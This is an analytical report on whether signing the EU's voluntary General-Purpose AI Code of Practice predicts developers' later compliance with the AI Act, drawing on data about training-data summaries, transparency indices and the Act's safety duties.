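# Whether voluntary AI codes of conduct predict later compliance with binding obligations

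## What it means for a signature to predict compliance

A voluntary AI code of conduct is a set of commitments that a developer may choose to sign and that carries no penalty of its own. Several such codes appeared before governments had finished writing binding laws on the same subjects or begun to enforce them. Journalists, customers and officials often expect a company that signs a code to obey the law when it arrives, and they expect trouble from a company that refuses. This expectation is plausible, but it can be tested against evidence, and other industries have much longer records of codes and laws existing side by side.

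The most direct test is now under way in the European Union. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU code), which thirteen independent experts had drafted to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. When a developer signs it, what should a regulator with a small staff, or a bank choosing whose model to buy, expect of that developer that they did not expect the day before? What should they expect of a developer that has publicly declined to sign?

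### The duties and their dates

The AI Act's rules on models apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other firms can build into many products. The duties come in two tiers.

Article 53 binds every provider, the Act's term for a company that places such a model on the EU market. The provider must keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. It must also give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Companies that release a model, including its weights, under a genuinely free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties but not from the copyright policy and the summary. The European Commission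 (2025) explains in its guidelines that these last two still apply because an open release need not reveal much about the training data or about how the developer dealt with copyright.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes that a model is in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Models released under an open licence are not exempt. According to *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025), the drafters of the EU code expected the tier to hold between 5 and 15 providers at any time, although the threshold already caught about 33 models.

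Both tiers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is larger. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Anyone counting breaches therefore has to check release dates, because a missing document can be a breach for one model and lawful for an older model from the same company.

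A later regulation amending the Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change this timetable. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as AI components in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, but the rules on models became enforceable on the original date, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that day.

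### What signing changes in law

Signing gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies. Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act allows providers to rely on a code of practice for this purpose until a harmonised standard exists, and Article 53(4) does the same for the lower tier. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Meeting one creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat the legal requirement as met unless someone shows otherwise. The EU code creates no such presumption. The European Parliament and Council said this explicitly in 2026, describing codes of this kind as having "limited legal effect", and they removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the Union.

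Signing still has practical advantages. The European Commission promised to focus its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the code, and it may lower a fine because of commitments they have carried out. The Commission also explained in its questions and answers on the code that, in the first year, the AI Office would regard signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith and would not reproach them for violating the Act.

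A provider that does not sign the code has the same duties as one that does, and must show by other adequate means that it meets them. The Commission expects it to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they suffice, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the code's measures. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider works. Refusing to sign is still lawful, and Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) describes non-signatories as free to report on their compliance in a different way.

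Signing the code, following it and complying with the Act are therefore separate events. A company can sign the code and then neglect its commitments, or ignore the code and satisfy the Act by another route. Even a developer that follows the copyright chapter in full may lose a copyright case, because the courts decide what copyright law requires.

The code also leaves out one of the lower-tier duties, the training-data summary, which has its own template from the Commission. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) shows that the transparency chapter covers the two documentation duties and the copyright chapter covers the copyright policy. If signatories publish better summaries than non-signatories, they will have done so without instructions from the code.

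### Who signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories. Six are large American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha have also signed. The other thirteen are Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta.

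The European Commission's list of signatories has shrunk from 28 names to 21. Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing no longer appear, and AI Studio Delta has joined. The list itself includes no explanation for the changes. The eight, none of which is a large developer, may have withdrawn, which signatories can do at any time, or the Commission may have decided that they were not model providers. For a study of compliance, the change matters mostly because a rate calculated over 28 signatories describes a different group from one calculated over 21.

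xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Its statement, which The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quoted, granted that part of the code promotes safety but described its copyright provisions as "clearly over-reach".

Meta declined altogether to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision on 18 July 2025 (Kroet, 2025). He said the code created legal uncertainties for model developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Commission, by contrast, maintains that the code adds nothing to what the Act already requires. Kaplan also predicted that the code would slow the development and release of frontier models in Europe. Meta is still not on the list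 of signatories.

The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not among the code's signatories. Absence is weaker evidence than a refusal, because the company may have considered the code and rejected it, or may never have considered it.

Meta was still willing to make and publish other commitments when it refused to sign the code. Four days before Kaplan's statement, it had issued version 1.1 of its own safety framework, a document on how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists it beside the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. A year later, Meta signed a different code under the AI Act, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) presented the signature as a continuation of labelling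 work that Meta had announced in February 2024. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed that code by the end of July 2026. Meta's refusal of the first code was therefore little help in predicting whether it would sign the second. The likeliest explanation is that the second code covered measures Meta was already taking or was content to take.

Not all the signatories approved of what they signed. Google's Kent Walker committed the company to the code while warning that it risked slowing AI development and deployment in Europe. Judging by their public statements, Google, xAI and Meta had overlapping objections but made three different decisions.

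### Prediction and causation

A signature predicts compliance if signatories comply more often than non-signatories, whatever the reason. Two quite different reasons are possible, and in practice they mix.

A signature could predict compliance because of a selection effect, meaning that signatories already differed from other companies before signing. Companies with large legal departments, established safety teams or cautious management may be more likely both to sign and to comply. In that case, the signature is evidence of what kind of company it is, but signing doesn't change the company's behaviour. Signing could also have a causal effect, leading a company to do things it would not otherwise have done. For example, a developer might hire staff to meet a commitment, discover gaps while filling in the code's documentation form, or hold back a release because it had promised an assessment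 first.

The safety chapter of the EU code shows how hard it is to separate the effect of signing from what companies were already doing. Prović notes that the safety framework it calls for mirrors policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had already drawn up. If those two companies later satisfy Article 55 more fully than Meta or DeepSeek, much of the difference may date from before July 2025. But the code also includes measures that the old policies lacked, such as risk thresholds defined in advance. If a company that had shown no sign of adopting such measures did so after signing, that would be better evidence that signing had some effect.

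A supervisor deciding which firms to examine first can use signatures as a predictor even if they reflect only selection, as an insurer uses a driver's age. A legislator deciding whether to commission another code needs to know whether signing causes compliance, because a code that attracts only firms that would comply anyway doesn't change anyone's conduct.

### Reasons to expect a link, and reasons to doubt one

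The best argument for expecting signatures to predict compliance is that compliance costs some companies less than others. A commitment to keep model documentation costs little for a company that already keeps it and much more for one that would have to reconstruct two years of training records. If both intend to honour what they sign, the first will sign more readily. After signing, concern for reputation gives a company another reason to comply, because journalists and customers can hold it to a public promise. Chatham House attributes many of the signatures to this sort of calculation, saying that companies protested but then signed because refusing risked non-compliance or damage to their reputations.

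If signing causes later compliance, it most plausibly does so by making companies prepare. Under the transparency chapter, a signatory completes a standard form for each model before it reaches the market, keeps the record for ten years, and responds within 14 days to requests from businesses that build on the model. Under the safety chapter, it gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework within five business days of confirming the framework. Signatories also sit on a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. A company that did all this from August 2025 had a year of practice before it could be fined.

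All of these arguments assume that signing places a burden on a company, but the act of signing places very little. The European Commission's *General FAQ* invites any current or potential future provider to complete a form, have a senior executive sign it, and send it in. The signatory can withdraw at any time. A company that doesn't intend to keep its commitments can sign as easily as one that has already met them, and for a year the AI Office would also have presumed that it was acting in good faith. When signing is this easy, a signature distinguishes the two kinds of company only if someone later checks whether they kept their commitments.

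Companies may also sign a code in the hope of persuading legislators that a law is unnecessary. Signing for that reason would be a bad sign for compliance with the law that follows. This motive fits codes that preceded legislation better than it fits the EU code, which was published nearly a year after the AI Act entered into force. Even so, the motive had not disappeared, since the chief executives of leading European companies were asking in early July 2025 for a two-year pause in applying the Act and the code.

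Refusing to sign is just as ambiguous. A company can object to particular terms, or to the idea that a voluntary text should settle the meaning of a statute, and still intend to obey the statute. A developer that expects regulators to hold it to every line has more reason to reject a line it cannot keep than a developer that regards the document as public relations, so some scrupulous companies will probably refuse. Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty is as consistent with this explanation as with a wish to do less, and only Meta's later conduct can show which is correct.

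### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows how much a signature could help predict compliance, and how easily the record could mislead. Suppose thirty developers have the same legal duty. Sixteen of the twenty that signed a code comply with the duty (80%), as do six of the ten that did not sign (60%).

| | Signatories | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Comply | 16 | 6 | 22 |
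| Breach the duty | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| True breach rate | 20% | 40% | 27% |
| Breaches that authorities find | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Recorded breach rate | 15% | 10% | 13% |

Before an observer knows who signed, the odds that a given developer complies are 22 to 8, or 2.75 to 1. For a developer known to be a signatory they are 16 to 4, or 4 to 1. The factor that turns the first figure into the second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how common signing is among compliant developers with how common it is among the rest:

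(16/22) ÷ (4/8) ≈ 1.45, and 2.75 × 1.45 ≈ 4.

A signature raises the estimated probability of compliance from 73% to 80%. That is useful to know, but a bank would be unwise to skip its own checks because of it. The lack of a signature moves the estimate further. Its likelihood ratio is (6/22) ÷ (4/8), or about 0.55, which lowers the odds of compliance to 1.5 to 1 and the probability to 60%. This difference arises whenever most companies sign, because the more common choice shifts the estimate less. Even so, six of the ten non-signatories in the example comply, so a supervisor who treated all ten as suspects would be wrong about most of them.

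The same table is consistent with opposite explanations of the gap. All thirty companies might have behaved the same way without the code, in which case the whole gap is a selection effect. Or only twelve of the twenty signatories might have complied without it. That is 60%, the same rate as the non-signatories, and signing would then have brought four companies into compliance. Choosing between these explanations requires more evidence, such as the companies' conduct before they signed, or data on a group that could not sign for reasons unrelated to its intentions.

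The distinction matters for policy. Suppose the gap is entirely due to selection, and a government impressed by it presses the ten others into signing without changing their conduct. All thirty are now signatories and 22 comply, so a signature no longer helps predict who will comply.

Chance is also a serious problem with groups this small. If the eight breaches were spread at random among the thirty companies, the signatories would have four or fewer about 23% of the time. The real groups are also small. The EU code has 21 full signatories, and the tier of models with systemic risk was meant to include at most 15 providers, so a gap of this size between signatories and others would not be convincing on its own.

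The last two rows of the table show the effect of detection bias, which arises when authorities find, or companies disclose, a larger share of one group's breaches than of another's. Suppose authorities find three of the signatories' four breaches, because signatories hand over more paperwork, but only one of the non-signatories' four. The public record would then show breach rates of 15% for signatories and 10% for non-signatories, although the true rates are 20% and 40%. An analyst who trusted the record would conclude that signing predicts slightly worse compliance. The order reverses because signatories breach half as often, but their breaches are three times as likely to be found. If the two detection rates were swapped, the record would show 5% for signatories and 30% for non-signatories, exaggerating a twofold gap into a sixfold one.

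Under the AI Act the bias could run in either direction. The Commission has announced that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for model access, which should expose more of their breaches. But signatories have promised to supply the AI Office regularly with documents in which it can find faults, and they include the companies whose models attract the most attention. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, about safety incidents. The same issue summarised an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers, who complained that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. Where that is so, a clean record may reflect good conduct or an uninformative declaration. The problem is much smaller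 for duties that anyone can check, such as publishing a document, because an outsider can check signatories and non-signatories in the same way.

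## Training-data summaries under the EU AI Act

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act imposes one such duty by requiring a public summary of training data. Researchers started looking for these summaries within months of the duty taking effect, so the public record is unusually good.

The summary is also a demanding test of whether signing the EU code predicts compliance, because the code does not cover it. The European Commission says the code "addresses other obligations", so a signatory that publishes no summary breaks the Act but not the code. The record can therefore show whether signatories are more likely than other companies to meet their legal duties in general, including duties they made no extra promise about.

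### What the template requires

The European Commission published the template in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began to apply. The template has three parts. In the first, the company identifies itself and the model and gives the types and rough amounts of training content. For text, it chooses from only three broad bands: under 1 billion tokens (short pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion.

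The second part covers data sources, including public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, material scraped from the web, data from users, and synthetic data (content that AI models generated). The company must list the large public datasets it used, name its crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), say when they ran, and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The third part covers how the company dealt with limits on mining copyrighted material and how it removed illegal content.

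The summary must be public by the day the model reaches the EU market, in a clearly visible place on the company's website and alongside the model wherever the company distributes it. If the company keeps training the model on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change. Several models can share a summary only if the content would be identical for all of them, and the summary must make clear which models it covers. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a family of models needs one summary or several, which makes it hard to count how many summaries are required.

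The AI Office may verify that a company filled in the summary template correctly, but it will not examine whether particular works were in the training data, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. This check can therefore show that a summary exists and is complete, but not that it is accurate.

### The first search

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) first looked for training-data summaries from six well-known developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla. They searched for phrases such as "public summary of training content" with search engines and AI search tools, then manually checked model repositories, legal pages and technical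 reports, but found no summary from any of the six.

The researchers next searched an index of open-source models, and by January 2026 they had four summaries. These covered SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform; Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative; Bielik from the Polish open project SpeakLeash; and Bria 3.2 from Bria AI, which makes image generators. Microsoft posted a fifth document with its Phi-4 model that looked much like the template, but did not present it as the summary the law requires.

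Of the four companies that published summaries, only Bria had signed the code, while four of the six for which no summary was found had signed all of it. The search method may make signatories look worse in this comparison. After finding no summaries from the six well-known companies, the researchers searched a place where open-source projects are easier to find than most signatories' commercial models.

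Blankvoort and colleagues graded what they found using 242 checks, which they call metrics. One checks for the provider's name, and another for its contact details. Each check earns one point, half a point or nothing, multiplied by a weight for importance. The scores for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency grade, and those for accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness grade.

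Apertus scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency (A) and 97.1% for usefulness (A+). Three others received a B+ for transparency. Microsoft's document scored 33.3% for transparency (D) and 24.5% for usefulness (F). Where the template asks about the use of public data, Microsoft wrote, "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

These grades do not show whether a summary complies with the law. The researchers treated the template's optional fields as compulsory to reward companies that volunteer more, so a summary can lose marks without any legal fault. They also skipped checks that did not apply, so Bria, which used only licensed images, and Apertus, which used only public datasets, had far fewer difficult questions to answer than a company that scrapes the web, buys data and trains on its customers' conversations. One researcher scored each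 document and another checked the scores, which is a weaker safeguard than having two people score independently.

The companies said little in their defence. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were working on understanding the requirements, and Mistral didn't respond. The Commission was already questioning whether the leading firms' vague descriptions met the rules, as Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported. Among the four that had published, only the Apertus team took up the researchers' offer to discuss the results. It accepted the faults they had found and promised to deal with them in its next summary. (The next one, for Apertus v1.5, got a B+ for transparency, down from an A.)

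### The count after enforcement began

Five days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries, 38 of which the lab had graded, and 20 models that it thought should have had a summary but did not. Most grades were around C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness. By 2 December, the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had grown to 80 summaries and 46 missing ones.

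Sorting that list by who signed the EU code gives the following. All rows except the last count summaries or models, not companies.

| | Full signatories | xAI (safety chapter only) | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries found | 53 | 2 | 25 |
| Summaries graded so far | 39 | 2 | 23 |
| Transparency grade of B or higher | 7 (18%) | 0 | 8 (35%) |
| Usefulness grade of C or higher | 21 (54%) | 2 | 14 (61%) |
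| Models with a summary missing | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Organisations with at least one summary | 13 of 21 | 1 | 14 |

All 46 missing summaries belong to full signatories. At face value, signatories have published about 54% of their required summaries, and everyone else has published 100%.

That cannot be right, because in August the lab complained that it could find a summary from only one Chinese company, and it named Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi, Huawei and Moonshot among those with recent models. None of these five appears in the December list, either as a publisher or as a company with a missing summary. Grok 4.1, which xAI released in November 2025, eight months before publishing its first summary, is also absent from the list. The researchers most likely went through the signatories' catalogues model by model but added other companies mainly when they found a summary. The lab calls its list of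 missing summaries preliminary, and for this comparison the list has a severe detection bias. Another 22 missing summaries from non-signatories would make the two rates equal, and a few prolific Chinese developers could account for them. However, some of those models may not be on the EU market, in which case their developers would not have to publish summaries for them.

Microsoft skews the signatories' total in the other direction, accounting for 20 of their 53 summaries. Many of these cover old models, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2 from 2023, whose summaries are not due until August 2027. Without Microsoft, signatories have 33 summaries and 45 gaps.

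The grades are less exposed to this problem and slightly favour non-signatories, but this advantage depends on very few documents. The table counts OpenLLM France as a non-signatory, although LINAGORA, a signatory, leads that consortium. Counting the consortium's two highly graded summaries as signatory summaries would change the transparency figures to 22% and 29%, and the usefulness figures to 56% and 57%.

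Counting companies instead of models makes signatories with large catalogues look only slightly better. Thirteen of the 21 signatories have published at least one summary. The lab could find none from IBM, ServiceNow, WRITER or Almawave, although it believes each is required to publish between one and four. LINAGORA, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta are not on the list under their own names, perhaps because they have no model that needs a summary. Only Pleias, Domyn, Aleph Alpha and Fastweb have published a summary and have none known to be missing. There is no comparable rate for non-signatories, because nobody has a complete list of the companies required to publish a summary.

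### Six large developers compared

The fairest comparison is between the six developers that the researchers looked for from the start, whether or not they had signed.

| Developer | EU code | Summaries found | Models missing one | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | 7 | 4 | C+ | D+ |
| Google | Signed | 2 | 14 | C+ | C |
| Anthropic | Signed | 9 | 6 | C, one C+ | D+ |
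| Mistral | Signed | 5 | 2 | C | C |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 2 | 0 | C and C+ | C |
| Meta | Declined | 3 | 0 | C | D+ |

The researchers could find no summary from any of the six companies in January, but by December they could find summaries from all six. Whether a company had signed the code therefore did not help predict whether it had published a summary on either date. Meta's grades match most of Anthropic's, and xAI's are as good as Google's or slightly worse, depending on the model.

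Signatories were not reliably the first to publish summaries, either. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* describes a dataset of the summaries published by July 2026. It included summaries from Google, OpenAI and Meta but not Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. Some may have been missed partly because they were hard to find, since the AI Accountability Lab later came across Anthropic's and Mistral's pages only by chance. Still, Meta, which had publicly refused to sign the code, was among the first large developers with a summary that outsiders could find.

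xAI followed later that month with a summary for Grok 4.5. According to Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, xAI stated there that it had not signed the code, which passes over the safety chapter, and that it honours opt-out signals from copyright holders directly. Maynard took xAI for the first company in the dataset to publish without signing, but Meta, Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative were already in it.

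The summaries' contents differ in ways that have little to do with the code. Meta, OpenAI and xAI answered yes to all six questions about types of source, while Google answered only three. The lab criticised Anthropic for phrases such as "some data was collected up to" a given date, Mistral for not identifying its crawler, and xAI for writing nothing in the part on illegal content about removing child sexual abuse material. It credited Anthropic and Mistral for providing separate summaries of models in the same family, which often revealed real differences between the models.

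Google prefers to publish one document for a whole model family, which partly explains its 14 gaps. If that document validly covers the Gemini models on the lab's list, several of the gaps disappear. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab accepts that OpenAI might not have to publish a second one if Sol is built on Luna. The lab still intends to treat such models as separate, because both are large and advanced enough to carry systemic risk.

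The template requires a list of the most heavily scraped domains, but as of August the lab had not found any provider that named the websites it crawled, whether or not it had signed the code.

The table also doesn't show whether summaries were late. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and Mistral released its Mistral 3 models in early December, both with only a short passage about training data. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by the European think tank Open Future, quoted those passages in full and found them far less detailed than the template requires. Both companies now count as having published summaries, but if the summaries were really absent in January, the companies were already in breach. Open Future found the short passages especially troubling because both companies had signed the code, which it read as a commitment to publish the summary as well. The Commission treats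 the code and the summary separately, which makes that reading doubtful but doesn't weaken the complaint about the law.

### Wider measures of transparency

Two broader studies compared signatories with other developers, and both found signatories slightly ahead. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their models, the models themselves, and how the models are used. Its published group averages imply that signatories led by about 11 points if xAI is counted as a signatory, and by about 19 if it is not. IBM, a signatory, scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. Without IBM, the gaps fall to about 4 and 11 points.

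Most of the difference came from disclosures about how people may use the models, such as usage policies. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses also did well, and three of the four in that group (IBM, WRITER and Amazon) had signed the code. Wan and colleagues had finalized all the scores before October 2025, less than three months after the code was published. Signing can hardly have changed much in that time, so any gap is mostly a selection effect.

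The other study comes from Bundesdruckerei, the German government's security printer, which built a benchmark to help public bodies choose language models. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) scored the public documentation of 39 models on 21 questions, each worth up to two points. Models from signatories averaged 27.6 out of 42, and the rest averaged 26.3.

But one of the 21 questions was whether the provider had signed the EU code, and signatories got two points for that while the others got none. Without that question, the order reverses, with signatories scoring 25.6 and the others still scoring 26.3. On training data, the subject closest to the summary, signatories earned 45.1% of the available points and the others 51.2%. Signatories did better on intended and acceptable uses, with 63.0% against 46.8%.

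Dalerci and colleagues conclude that signing does not increase transparency about training data or computing costs, but the groups they compared differ too much to support that causal claim. All 18 signatory models came from four companies (Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI), while the other group contained more models with openly released weights, whose developers have to provide more documentation to make them usable.

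Neither study measures compliance with the AI Act. The questions in MÖVE follow the documentation form that accompanies the code, but the law requires companies to give most of that information to the AI Office on request, not to publish it. A company could therefore keep complete documentation and still score badly because it published none of it. Many of the models in MÖVE, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, also date from 2024, before any of these duties applied. The index covers some matters on which Article 53 requires no public statement, such as a model's effect on the economy. IBM has the best score ever on the index, but the AI Accountability Lab could not find training-data summaries for four of its Granite models.

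### Other explanations for who published

If signatures don't explain the pattern, other factors might. Maynard suggested in July that the gap between publishers and the rest came mostly from timing, because older models have a later deadline. That explains some of the missing summaries, but not the important ones. Maynard mentioned that a summary was missing for Claude Fable 5, which was then Anthropic's flagship and too new for the later deadline. The lab also left older models out of its August count of missing summaries, and its December list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2, which all came out after the duty began. Microsoft has published summaries for models it could have left until 2027.

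Open release explains compliance less well than it seemed to in January, when three of the four summaries came from projects that publish their models openly. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS still has no summary that the lab can find, DeepSeek-V4 received a D+ for both transparency and usefulness, and Microsoft's openly released Phi-4 has the worst grades of all. People who share models on Hugging Face also seem largely unconcerned with the law. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than four million description pages, a million discussions and 73 million records of changes on the site, and found only about 1,500 items that mention the AI Act. Most of the pages describe models and applications that don't require a summary, so this is weak evidence about developers that must publish one.

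Open training data seems to matter more than open weights. The only summaries with an A or better on both measures come from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France, which all build on openly available text. Such developers can fill in the form easily and without revealing anything embarrassing. Pleias signed the code, but the Swiss AI Initiative did not.

A company that has scraped much of the web may give evidence to people who want to sue it when it publishes a training-data summary. The Law Society of Ireland warns that the disclosures could create legal exposure for providers, and the AI Accountability Lab found that no summary mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. Legal exposure probably accounts for much of what looks like an effect of company size. Large developers can certainly afford the work, and *How Big AI Developers are Skirting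 a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) notes that small teams have managed it without being overburdened. Size does make full compliance harder when compliance is counted by model, because Google launches more models in a year than Pleias does.

The timing of the summaries best fits the approach of enforcement. The list of large signatories hardly changed after August 2025, yet the researchers found four summaries in January 2026, when the Commission could not fine anyone, and 39 in the week after it could. Open Future had predicted this in December 2025, describing a "game of chicken" in which each company waited for another to publish first. Some of the increase must come from new models and better searching, and a California law had also required developers to describe their training data since January. But signatories and non-signatories published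 at about the same time, as one would expect if they were responding to the same deadline.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, inferred from the requests that the office expected companies either to have signed the code or to have met its three chapters another way. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than thirty companies had been questioned about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the companies, and Anthropic, OpenAI,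 Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

Earlier that month, MiniMax was the only Chinese company whose summary the lab could find. By December, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had also published summaries. None of the four companies has signed the code.

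## Safety and security duties under the EU AI Act

Compliance with the Act's safety duties is much harder for outsiders to check than whether a company has published a training-data summary, because companies do most of the safety work internally and report on it to the AI Office. But the EU code has a chapter on these duties, so companies that signed it made detailed promises about the same matters the law covers. If signing predicts compliance with any of the Act's duties, it should predict compliance with these.

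### From four duties to ten commitments

*Article 55* of the AI Act sets out four duties in a few lines: evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. Evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must reduce risks from the model's development as well as its release or use, and must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The article sets no numerical limit on risk and no deadline in days for reporting.

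The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) expands the four duties into ten more detailed commitments, which cover a model from development to public use.

The first duty is to write a safety framework. The company divides each major risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and describes the protections it would need at each tier. At least one tier must be higher than any the current model has reached. The company also estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and review it at least once a year after that. The review must list any times the company departed from the framework and explain why.

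The company must then complete a full risk assessment before releasing the model. It identifies the risks, develops scenarios for how each could cause harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the results with its risk tiers, leaving a safety margin in case, for example, the tests understated the model's abilities. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and repeat the assessment. This rule applies to developing and using a model as well as to selling it, which became important in 2026.

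The company records all this in a Model Report, which the AI Office should receive by the day of release. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that explanation. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can interpret the results. A company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. It must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident or near miss undermines the original reasoning.

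After release, the company has to keep monitoring how people use the model and give independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
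| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The same deadlines apply if the company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the incident. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Samwald and colleagues stated that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

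The deadlines are precise, but much of the rest depends on the company's judgement. Each company defines its own risk tiers and decides whether its model's risks are acceptable, so two signatories could follow the chapter and accept quite different risks. Some frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses for cases where a company might advance its models' capabilities because a competitor has deployed something potentially unsafe. The AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The public sees little of this reasoning, since companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

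### How the AI Office treats signatories and others

According to the European Commission, a company that opts out of a chapter loses the easier way of showing compliance on that subject only. xAI is therefore a signatory for the safety duties, like OpenAI or Google.

The Commission said that signatories would benefit from "increased trust" because they are open about the measures they take. For the first year, it also offered to work closely with them in particular, so that their models could keep reaching the EU market without delays. It gave cybersecurity as an example of a commitment that might take time to carry out. Its two explanatory documents differ slightly on how lenient the AI Office would be. One says the office would "not necessarily" treat a partly implemented commitment as broken, while the other leaves out "necessarily".

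The law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a potential two-tier system, in which signatories have a one-year grace period from scrutiny even if they fall short of the code, while non-signatories have none. The firm gave 2 August 2025 as the end of the grace period, but it ended a year later. In practice the difference was smaller, because the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the Act's general-purpose AI rules until August 2026. Non-signatories could mostly expect extra work, such as a gap analysis and more requests for information.

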